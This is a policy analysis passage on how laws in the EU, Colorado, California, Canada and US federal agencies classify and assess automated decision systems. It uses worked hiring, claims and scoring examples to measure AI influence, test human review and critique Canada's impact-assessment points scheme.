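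### Why a stated weight misleads

In an invented example, an employer receives 1,000 applications for 20 warehouse jobs. Software scores them all and passes the top 100 to recruiters, who read and mark them. The recruiters' mark counts for 90% of the final mark and the software's score for 10%, and the 20 applicants with the highest final marks get the jobs. When asked how much the AI matters, the employer says it accounts for 10% of the decision.

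The software alone decided the outcome for the 900 applicants whose files nobody read, a stage the company's description leaves out. The stated 10% weight covers only the last stage, and it overstates the software's influence there, which is close to zero. All 100 remaining applicants received software scores between 80 and 100, so the software's part of the final mark differs by at most 2 points between any two of them. If the recruiters' marks range from 30 to 90, their part differs by up to 54 points.

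Colorado's August draft could encourage disclosures that are accurate but misleading. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a letter telling an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with her interviewers' scores. If the same score had also decided who got an interview, the letter would mislead her about the process even though it stated the score's weight correctly.

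The four tests treat the two groups of unsuccessful applicants differently:

| Test | The 900 nobody read | The 80 read but not hired |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" (GDPR) | Covered | Probably not, if recruiters really assess the files |
| "Substantially replace" (California) | Covered | Not covered, if the recruiters meet the three conditions |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado, 2026) | Covered | Open to dispute |
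| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, 2024) | Covered | Covered |

All four tests, even the narrowest, cover the initial cut. An employer that looks only at the final mark would wrongly conclude that most of them don't apply. Colorado's allowance for consistent cut-offs shouldn't exempt the employer, at least as the August draft worded it, because it applied to *other* criteria, such as a minimum grade average, rather than to the AI's own score.

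### The removal test

A better measure of influence is the share of outcomes that change when the AI output is removed. For example, an employer that uses hiring software would compare the people it hired with those it would have hired without the software, and count how many are different.

The company can easily remove the score from the final mark because it already has the recruiters' marks. If recalculating the list from those marks alone replaces one of the 20 people hired, the influence of the final-stage score is 1 in 20, or 5%.

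Removing the initial cut requires new information, because nobody knows what recruiters would have thought of the other 900. The company can draw 90 of those files at random and have recruiters mark them without seeing the scores. Suppose the 20th-best recruiters' mark among the original 100 was 74, and 3 of the 90 files beat it. Scaled up to all 900, that makes about 30 rejected applicants who would have cleared the bar. With the original 20, roughly 50 people would have been competing for 20 jobs. If the two groups are about equally strong, the share of hires that would change is

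m ÷ (h + m) = 30 ÷ (20 + 30) = 60%,

where h is the number of hires and m is the estimated number of rejected applicants above the bar. About 12 of the 20 jobs would have gone to someone else.

The estimate is rough because the sample contains only three strong files. The 95% confidence interval for m runs from about 6 to 85, so the influence could be anywhere between 23% and 81%. Even 23% would be hard to call trivial, so a day or two of reading is enough to tell whether this tool matters.

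The choice of denominator can hide a system's influence. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 jobs, and using the software means that 12 people lose jobs and 12 others gain them. The outcome changes for only 24 applicants, or 2.4%. That figure could never exceed 4%, however arbitrary the software was, because most applicants would be rejected either way. Where few people succeed, the company should report the share of successful outcomes that change. Where few fail, as with routine benefit renewals, it should report the share of refusals that change.

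To run the test, a company needs to keep:

- the score of every applicant, including those it rejected, with the model version and cut-off in use at the time;
- recruiters' marks, with a record of whether they had seen the score first;
- a random sample of files from below the cut-off, marked blind;
- a second, independent set of marks for some of the files.

The second set of marks is needed because people disagree with each other. If two groups of recruiters reading the same files would pick lists that differ by 30%, then ordinary human inconsistency accounts for part of a 60% change after removing the AI. Many companies delete low-scoring applications or never store the scores, so they can't reconstruct this evidence later.

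The company also has to specify what would replace the AI. The calculation above assumes that recruiters would read every application. They might actually read only the first 100 to arrive, which would probably change even more of the list. Assuming they read everything gives a cleaner measure of influence, but the realistic alternative is more useful for deciding whether to keep the tool.

The software can be important even when the removal test gives a result of zero. If it picks exactly the people recruiters would have picked, removing it changes nothing, yet it still rejects 900 people without a human reading their files. People may not notice when an update makes it worse. Colorado's wording allows for this, since an output can count if it meaningfully alters *how* someone makes a decision. None of the four laws prescribes a removal test, so a company should treat the result as evidence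 and also record whether a person sees each file.

### What makes human review real

In California, a system falls outside the rules if a competent person is involved before the decision is made. In Colorado, an applicant can request human review after an adverse decision. Under the October draft, human review can also help a company rebut the presumption.

| Element | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
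| Authority | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override it |
| Knowledge | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has training, and can understand the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors |
| Evidence | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Considers the available primary evidence |
| Independence | Can decide on the basis of that analysis | Does not default to the output |

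Crenshaw describes Colorado's statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with the authority to override. This description omits the two hardest requirements, that the reviewer look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Without them, an experienced manager who simply approves a list of scores would count as a human reviewer.

Neither state specifies how much time a reviewer needs, but the other conditions are meaningless if the reviewer doesn't have enough. A recruiter who has four hours to check 100 files gets 2.4 minutes for each, including the time to open it. An auditor can calculate this figure from the system's logs without asking reviewers what they were thinking.

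Colorado requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 900 applicants in the example asked for a review and each review took fifteen minutes, the employer would need 225 hours, and it might well refuse. The exception is most useful to the companies that automate the most, because they would have the most reviews to do.

### How often reviewers follow the software

Experiments suggest that people who can overrule an AI's recommendations often don't. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked each group at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even when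 they considered them poor or unimportant, so asking reviewers whether the software influenced them is not a reliable check.

Those participants weren't deciding real cases. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would do better. Its 1,400 participants, who worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

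A system also seems to influence a decision more when disagreeing with it takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. Hiring is very different from labelling, but many companies require a written reason for departing from a recommendation and none for accepting it, which probably has a similar effect. Requiring a short reason in both cases would remove this incentive to accept.

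Reviewers may agree with a system often because they defer to it or because it is usually right. To find out which, a company can plant known errors, such as a falsely low score for a well-qualified applicant, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they agree with the software 95% of the time but catch nine out of ten planted errors, they are probably checking its output. If they catch only one in ten, the company should classify the tool as though no one were reviewing it. The planted files must be fictitious, or someone must correct the scores before the decisions go out.

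## Scoring a use to set how much assessment it gets

Laws on automated decisions mostly sort software into two groups, covered and not covered. Canada's federal government instead assesses uses in stages, giving each system a score and requiring more checks as the score rises. How well this works depends on how the points add up and how easily a department can lower its own score.

### Canada's questionnaire

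The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into use. The directive applies to technology that assists or replaces officials' judgement, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that only support a decision. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by arguing that an officer makes the final decision, or that the software doesn't "materially influence" the outcome.

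*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that amendments in 2023 extended the directive to the government's internal services. If our employer were a Canadian federal department, it would probably have to score its applicant-ranking software. It wouldn't have to score the spelling tool, because that tool plays no part in an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

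The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
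| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The department then works out its level in four steps:

1. It adds up the points for the risk questions. This is the raw impact score, R.
2. It adds up the points for the mitigation questions. This is the mitigation score, M, with a maximum of 77.
3. If M is at least 80% of the maximum, it deducts 15% from R. Otherwise R stays as it is.
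4. It divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the tool's questions. In the impact area, officials rate the possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests on a four-level scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They also say whether the effects are reversible and how long they could last. The questions in the data area cover the data's security classification, who collected the data, and whether the system connects to other IT systems.

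Data can therefore contribute slightly more points than impact. A system with the worst answer to every impact question would get 52 points, or 31% of the total, which would put it at Level II if it scored nothing in other areas. A very dangerous system would pick up some points elsewhere, but one that uses an old formula and little data could still score surprisingly low. An impact question is worth 2.6 points on average, or about 1.5% of the total, so changing one answer from "moderate" to "very high" will rarely change the level.

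The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. So a department that hasn't found out whether its system could harm people's health gets a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would give departments a reason to investigate, though it would push many early projects into Level IV. Canada partly deals with this by requiring the assessment twice, once at the start of design and again before launch, when there should be fewer unknowns. It would be sensible to treat "unknown" as the worst answer in the second assessment.

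Scores from different years of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* aren't directly comparable. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points, so a raw score of 60 was 48% of the maximum then and would be 36% now.

### What each level requires

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
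| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

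These duties come from the April 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records further amendments in June 2025, so a department should check each entry against the current appendix. *Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, gives the same rule about final decisions at Levels III and IV.

The requirements change most between Levels II and III. Software can refuse a benefit at Levels I and II without anyone reviewing the claim, but from Level III up, a person has to make the decision and a senior official has to approve the system.

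### How one point can change the level

Suppose a department builds software to assess benefit claims, and its raw score is 91 of 169 points, or 54%. That is Level III. If its mitigation score is 61 of 77, or 79%, it gets no deduction. With one more mitigation point it passes 80%, and the calculation becomes

54% × 0.85 = 45.9%,

which is Level II. (Deducting 15 percentage points instead would give 39%, also Level II.) The claims and the possible harm haven't changed, but a person no longer has to make the final decision.

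The deduction can bring raw scores between 51% and about 58% down to Level II, and those between 76% and about 88% down to Level III. Because 15% of a larger score is more points, the deduction can lower the level for half of the Level IV range but only a third of the Level III range. This is odd, since a mistaken reduction would matter most for the most dangerous systems.

A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone. It needs 62 mitigation points. Consultations are worth at most 10, and the remaining questions, on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, are worth 67.

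### Should mitigation lower the level?

There is a reasonable argument for the deduction. In the break-even inequality, an assessment is worth p × L × r, so a safeguard that halves the probability of harm also halves the assessment's value. Departments may also build safeguards early, when they are cheap, if doing so can earn a lower level.

However, the department reports its own safeguards, and some duties at the higher level help reveal whether those safeguards work. In a Level III claims system, a person must make each decision, and that person might notice that the audit trail is incomplete or that the appeals process takes a year. If the department can use the audit trail and the appeals process to lower the system's score to Level II, it loses this check on both.

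Departments also get some of the credit for things they have to do anyway. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists recourse for clients as a baseline requirement at every level, yet the mitigation questions also cover a recourse process. The Secretariat states on the same page that carrying out the measures required at a level "does not alter the impact level", which is the right principle, but the deduction seems to weaken it.

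The department should lower a system's assessment level for limits on what the system can do, but not for safeguards against its mistakes. Software that can approve a claim but never refuse one can't wrongly deny anyone a benefit, so its level should be lower. Software that can refuse claims harms the people it wrongly refuses until their appeals succeed, even if the appeals process is good, and some will never appeal. The department should set the level as if the appeals process didn't exist, then consider that process when deciding whether to launch.

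Evidence from use could later justify a lower level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a November 2024 draft, would have departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and each time staff override the system. A year of such records would provide much more evidence about the safeguards than a questionnaire completed before launch.

### What the published assessments show

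*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canadian departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024. Nearly half were for immigration systems. These assessments are too few and too concentrated in one department to show how automated decisions across the government would be distributed among the four levels.

By comparison, Canada's federal AI register lists 409 systems, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). The register is more recent, and many of its entries presumably have nothing to do with decisions about individuals, so the gap doesn't mean that departments skipped nearly 400 assessments. But an auditor could start with the registered systems that have no assessment, since each should have a reason for not needing one.

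Some published scores are low. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment insurance recalculations, the raw score is 30 and the level is I. The mitigation score, 29, was too low for a deduction, but the system was already at the lowest level without one.

The assessment for ArriveCAN, the app that checked travellers' vaccination status during the pandemic, gave it a low score on the grounds that a border officer could correct any error. In 2022 a fault in the app told about 10,000 vaccinated travellers to quarantine. The error was reversible in principle, but many of those travellers had presumably spent days at home before anyone reversed it. Officials who rate an effect as "reversible" should also say who will notice the error, and how soon.

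*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what applicants for Canadian visitor visas wrote on Reddit with the assessment of software that sorts their applications by risk. The assessment uses a questionnaire made up largely of predefined questions, often answered with yes or no or a rating on a scale. Applicants wrote a great deal about waiting and about how little they could learn of the reasons for a decision. Sorting software affects who waits longest, but the questionnaire deals mainly with the effects of the decision itself. The posts can show that the form has no good place to record these harms, but not how common the harms are, because people who post on Reddit may be unusually dissatisfied.

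Some tools may never be scored. Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to summarise visa files. Das and colleagues report lawyers' concerns that officers relied on the summaries instead of reading the full applications. The department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and makes no decisions. But the directive covers systems that assist someone's judgement, even if they don't use AI or make decisions, and summarising a file for an officer seems to do that.

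The quality of the answers varies too. Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the process, told Kaye that departments don't have to work with his team, and that IT staff often completed the early assessments without knowing enough about law or social effects. Kaye also describes an additional analysis that one department published of a work-permit tool, broken down by gender, age and other factors. Immigration lawyers learned from it that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants, which they could use to help clients in a way that a "Level II" rating would not have allowed.

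### The GDPR's two-out-of-nine rule

The GDPR uses a simpler trigger. Under its Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article names three cases in which this is always necessary:

- a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, on which the organisation bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
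- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.

For everything else, European data protection regulators published guidelines in 2017 with nine criteria:

1. evaluation or scoring of people;
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. sensitive or highly personal data;
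5. data processed on a large scale;
6. matching or combining datasets;
7. data about vulnerable people, including employees, who can't easily refuse their employer;
8. innovative use of technology;
9. processing that can stop someone from exercising a right or using a service.

The regulators' working rule is that an organisation should usually carry out the assessment if its processing meets two of the nine criteria. One criterion can be enough if the risk is serious, and an organisation that meets two but sees no high risk should write down why.

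Our employer's ranking software scores applicants, helps decide who gets a job and handles 20,000 applications a year. It meets at least two criteria and probably four. The spelling tool might count as innovative, but the press releases it checks contain few personal details, so it meets one criterion at most. An HR assistant that answers employees' questions about sick leave is a less obvious case. It meets two criteria because it handles health data about people who depend on the employer, even though it doesn't score or decide anything.

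The rule takes minutes to apply, and an outsider can repeat the count. But it gives every criterion the same weight, whether the processing combines two harmless mailing lists or decides who gets medical treatment. National authorities partly make up for this weakness with lists of the kinds of processing that always need an assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing these national lists with EU-wide ones.

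Under the GDPR, an organisation that finds a high risk it can't reduce must consult its data protection authority before it starts processing the data. Safeguards formally count only after the decision to carry out an assessment, when they strongly affect what happens next, which is the reverse of Canada's order. An organisation that wants to avoid the assessment can still argue that its safeguards make the risk low.

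### Article 27 and fundamental rights

The EU AI Act has its own assessment, of effects on fundamental rights, and the trigger depends on who uses the system as well as what it is for. Article 27 applies to two groups of deployers:

| Deployer | High-risk systems that need an assessment |
|---|---|
| Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services | All uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure |
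| Any other deployer | Scoring people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment or pricing in life and health insurance |

A public employment office that ranks jobseekers falls into the first group. A private university that uses AI to choose students might too, because education can be a public service even when a private organisation provides it. A bank scoring consumers falls into the second group. Our employer, a private company hiring warehouse staff, falls into neither.

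The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who may be affected, and what specific harms are likely. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the national supervisor, on a form that the Act requires the EU's AI Office to prepare. The duty applies to the first use, and the deployer must update the assessment when one of these details changes.

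A private employer exempt from Article 27 will almost certainly still need a data protection impact assessment for its ranking software. That assessment covers risks to people's rights and freedoms, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. It overlaps with the Article 27 assessment, so the Act lets deployers reuse whatever their data protection assessment already covers. But an exempt employer doesn't have to send its assessment to anyone unless a high risk remains, so a regulator may see it only after a complaint.

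A long form won't help much if deployers fill it in alone. In its *Statement on ensuring effective Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025), ENNHRI, the network of European human rights institutions, asks the European Commission for detailed guidelines to accompany the form. ENNHRI considers it essential to involve affected people and the bodies that represent them, and argues that early advice could also save money. A bank scoring loan applicants, for example, might learn from a disability organisation that employment gaps often follow illness, a link its own data wouldn't show.

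### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) set a single threshold for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* explains that AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The protected interests include civil rights, privacy and access to things such as housing, credit and employment. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists the remaining ones as health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets and access to critical government services.

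The memo replaced two categories from the Biden administration, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Its main phrase, "principal basis," was already in the earlier rules. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, notes that those rules defined rights-impacting AI by whether its output was a principal basis for a decision. The definition of an AI system, quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

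"Principal basis" is a higher bar than "assists", the word in Canada's directive. If an agency's recruiters interview every applicant and glance at a software score afterwards, Canada's rule would cover the software and the American one probably wouldn't. But the American rule says "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. An agency that gives a score and an interview equal weight shouldn't be able to argue that neither is the principal one.

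To reduce such arguments, OMB lists purposes for which it presumes AI is high-impact, including safety functions in dams and power grids, medical diagnosis, law enforcement's risk assessments of individuals, decisions about federal benefits, and hiring for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use doesn't meet the definition. It might be able to do so for hospital software that transcribes a doctor's notes word for word, but shouldn't be able to if the software also suggests a diagnosis.

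High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies are supposed to stop any high-impact use that still doesn't comply.

The exception is a waiver, which an agency's chief AI officer can grant for a particular use after deciding in writing that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. This is better than Canada's deduction in one respect, because a waived system stays in the high-impact category and anyone can see that the agency has excused it from something. A Canadian system that drops from Level III to Level II just has fewer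 duties.

Agencies classify their own systems, and the Federation of American Scientists warns of a growing risk of fragmented governance, with uneven protection for the people most affected. Someone checking how an agency has applied the test since April 2026 should look first for uses on the presumed list that its public inventory doesn't mark as high-impact. A low number of waivers may be a good sign, or it may mean that the agency rarely labels uses high-impact, so it is informative only alongside the number of high-impact uses.

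### How financial supervisors grade AI

Banks have graded their models for years, because a large bank may run hundreds of them and can't examine each in equal depth. Supervisors mostly specify what the grade should depend on and let each bank design its own scale.

| Supervisor | What the grade depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Impact, complexity and reliance | Proposed in November 2025 |
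| Canada's banking supervisor, guideline E-23 | The importance and size of what the model covers, its complexity and autonomy, and its effect on customers | Final since September 2025, and applies from 1 May 2027 |
| The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, statement SS1/23 | Materiality and complexity | In effect since May 2024, for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital |
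| US Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), guidance SR 11-7 | Materiality and complexity | Issued in 2011, and loosened for small banks in October 2025 |

Singapore's proposal is the only one of these written specifically for AI. In it, impact means the consequences for the firm, its customers and others if the AI goes wrong. Complexity includes how new the technology is and how hard it is to explain. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the AI, including how far the AI acts without human involvement. The Canadian guideline covers AI as one kind of model and applies to insurers as well as banks.

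US guidance is the least settled. The 2011 guidance was the usual reference for years, but in October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they could validate models less often when the risk was low. It was also considering wider changes. A US bank should confirm which guidance is in force before basing a scale on it.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example grades two systems. Its loan model is a simple formula that approves most of its loans, and a new language model drafts letters that staff check before sending:

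| | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | High | Low | High |
| Letter drafting | Low | High | Low |

The formula clearly needs more attention. But if the lender averages the three grades, the formula's simplicity lowers its overall grade and the drafting tool's complexity raises that tool's grade. Complexity is a good guide to how to test a model, since a neural network takes more work to examine than a formula with six terms, but simplicity is a poor reason to test a model less when a mistake would affect every borrower. The lender could let high complexity raise a model's overall grade without letting low complexity reduce it.

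These grades also depend on whose losses the supervisor considers. The UK statement is mainly about keeping banks sound, so a model covering a small portfolio can get a low grade even if it wrongly refuses every disabled applicant. Singapore and Canada include effects on customers, which adds some impact materiality to a system built around the firm's finances.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects someone independent to review how a bank has assigned its tiers. That makes self-classification seem much less worrying, because the team that wants to launch a model quickly isn't the only one grading it.

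### When adding points hides a severe harm

The choice between adding points and letting one factor decide matters more than the exact number of points. In an invented example, an organisation rates each use from 0 to 4 on five factors, adds the ratings, converts the total to a percentage and uses it to assign one of Canada's four levels. It scores an old formula that decides which patients nurses should check overnight on a ward, and a chatbot that answers questions about phone bills.

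| Factor | Overnight checks | Billing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to health | 4 | 0 |
| Financial harm | 0 | 1 |
| Number of people | 1 | 4 |
| Personal data | 2 | 3 |
| Complexity | 0 | 4 |
| Total out of 20 | 7 | 12 |
| Score | 35% | 60% |
| Level | II | III |

The formula could lead to someone's death, but it gets less scrutiny than the chatbot because it is simple and serves one ward. Its four low ratings offset the severe one in the average. Changing the weights would help with this pair, but almost any set of weights would have the same problem with some other possible system.

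One problem is that the total adds factors that should be multiplied. Expected harm is roughly the number of people multiplied by the probability and size of the loss for each. Affecting a million people matters a great deal if each could lose a home and hardly at all if each might see a misspelt word, yet the scale adds the same 4 points in both cases. Adding ratings would be equivalent to multiplying if each step on every factor represented the same proportional increase, say tenfold. But "moderate" and "high" have no such fixed ratio, and nobody can say how many people are equivalent to one more point for complexity.

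A rule that any one criterion is enough avoids averaging. If a 4 for harm to health always means Level III, the ward formula gets Level III whatever its other ratings. The EU's list of high-risk uses works in roughly this way, since a system needs to match only one entry. The drawback is false inclusions, and they multiply as the list of criteria grows. Suppose a routine tool has a 5% chance of meeting each of nine criteria by accident, perhaps because someone read the wording too broadly. If the criteria are independent, the chance that it meets at least one is

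1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

If meeting one criterion is enough, more than a third of routine tools would get a full assessment. Requiring two, as the GDPR's working rule usually does, lowers that to about 7%, but a severe use that meets only one criterion then won't get a full assessment unless someone applies the exception for serious cases. In practice the criteria aren't independent (a tool that scores people usually also handles their data at scale), so the true figures will differ, but requiring a second criterion will still remove many accidental matches.

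Additive scores are better at catching uses with several moderate problems. A rule triggered by a single 4 would miss a system rated 3 on all five factors. Under additive scoring, that system totals 15 out of 20, or 75%, which puts it at the top of Level III.

An organisation can have both by calculating two levels and using the higher one:

final level = the higher of (level from the total, level from the worst single harm).

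The ward formula's total puts it at Level II, but its rating for harm to health puts it at Level III, so it gets Level III. The chatbot stays at Level III because of its total. Only ratings of harm should set this second level. If complexity or the number of people affected could also set it, a spelling tool used by 50,000 staff would need the same review as a system that decides who gets medical care.

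Under the same rule, safeguards may reduce the total score, as they do in Canada, but the level set by the worst single harm drops only if a design change makes that harm impossible. If the hospital thinks Level III is excessive for its formula, it can keep the level and record a waiver for the specific duty it wants to drop, with a reason and a review date.

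## Catching internal tools whose role has grown

Organisations usually classify an AI use once, before launch, but office tools keep changing after that. A tool that needed only one line in the AI register in January may be influencing important decisions by October, even if nobody has broken a rule.

### How a minor tool becomes an important one

A tool's role can grow when its supplier replaces the model behind it. Suppose a customer service team uses software that condenses each complaint into two lines. The old model mostly copied the customer's own sentences. The new one writes better, and sometimes adds that a complaint "appears unfounded". The button, the contract and the register entry haven't changed, but the software now sometimes assesses complaints as well as summarising them, and staff may leave the ones it describes as unfounded until last.

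A tool can also gain permission to act. An assistant that drafts emails to suppliers can do little harm while a buyer reads every draft. If someone then changes a setting so that it can send routine messages and confirm orders of up to $5,000 itself, a mistake can commit the company to a purchase.

Staff can come to rely on a tool more even when the software doesn't change. For example, a manager who receives a summary with every contract might read both at first. If the summaries are good, she may start opening the contract only when the summary mentions a problem. If a summary then omits an automatic renewal clause, she may not find out until the bill arrives. Growing reliance is hard to detect because it doesn't show up in the software's settings, though document logs might show that staff are opening contracts less often.

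Small uses can also add up. Suppose 300 managers use the office chatbot to condense their staff's self-assessments before the annual pay review. Each manages eight people, and a flaw in the summaries gives each person a 1-in-100 chance of losing a $500 rise. The expected loss is $40 per manager (8 × 0.01 × $500), too little to justify an assessment that costs $2,000, but it is $12,000 across the company. An assessment that prevented 40% of the company-wide loss would prevent $4,800 of it, more than twice what the assessment costs, but no single manager has a reason to ask for one.

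The sum also leaves out the effect of repeated mistakes. Three hundred managers reading for themselves make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across the company, whereas a shared model tends to repeat the same one. If it omits the achievements of people who write in a second language, they lose out under every manager. Companies sometimes split a use deliberately to stay below a threshold, but nobody did that here.

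The IRS, the US tax agency, developed software to help select tax returns to audit for research. Two other business units now use it to choose audits based on the risk of noncompliance. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in March 2026 that the IRS had listed all three uses under one entry. IRS officials argued that the uses belonged together because they had a similar goal.

GAO wanted separate entries because the programmes affect different groups of taxpayers, and one use might be high-impact when another isn't. Its argument seems stronger. A flaw in selecting returns for research distorts the agency's statistics, but the same flaw in risk-based selection could lead the agency to audit the same group of taxpayers year after year.

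### Everyday tools in US federal registers

Most US federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 everyday uses that an agency may report collectively, including:

- writing first drafts and improving written text;
- summarising long reports;
- transcribing or summarising virtual meetings and interviews;
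- sorting incoming email;
- generating code;
- booking travel.

An agency must report each of the 20 listed uses, but only once, even if many offices have the same use. OMB considers it impracticable to require a separate entry for every off-the-shelf product. Other uses need individual entries, with exceptions for national security systems, intelligence agencies and most basic or applied research. A high-impact use (broadly, one whose output is a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety) needs its own entry even if it is among the 20.

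That condition matters a great deal because the list describes tasks without their purpose, so agencies have to notice differences in purpose themselves. "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" could refer to a think-tank paper or to the medical evidence in a disability claim. An official might transcribe an interview with a colleague about office parking or with someone seeking asylum.

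Outsiders can learn little from a collective entry. In its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the US International Trade Commission, which investigates trade disputes, reported no covered uses beyond off-the-shelf products. Staff use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise meetings, prioritise email and write first drafts, with 1 to 100 users for each task. Those drafts may all be routine, but the entry would look the same if some were findings in a trade case. A column for the most consequential document staff draft with the tool would make such entries more informative.

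A collective entry can also cover a large amount of work. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If 10,000 employees each saved that much, the chatbot would replace 20,000 hours of work a week, or about 500 full-time jobs.

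For purchases, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) exempts common commercial products with embedded AI. Agencies have to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor can meet both criteria, but one that an agency uses primarily for its AI functions probably can't.

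This test depends partly on how people use the product, which can change long after the purchase. An agency that bought a word processor for typing in 2022 might now use a model inside it to write most of its reports. Unless the agency repeats the test when it renews the licence, it may never notice that the exemption no longer applies.

The exemption also shouldn't protect an office that uses a common product to decide people's claims. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies its safeguards to AI functions, not to all of the software that contains them, and it rules out treating a system as too simple to count as AI.

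### What the latest counts show

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 individual uses, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which counts 56 submitting agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and reports a 69% increase, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The agency counts may differ because some agencies submitted only a list of commercial products.

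More than a quarter of the increase that Brookings found came from NASA, whose count rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research uses and that its use of AI hadn't changed much. An inventory can therefore grow quickly without any tool becoming more important. The count also doesn't necessarily change when a tool already in the inventory becomes much more important.

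Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024 they had classified 351, or 16.5%, as affecting rights or safety. The definition changed between the two years, so the lower share doesn't show that federal AI became less consequential. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost theirs. Eight uses gained the label for the first time.

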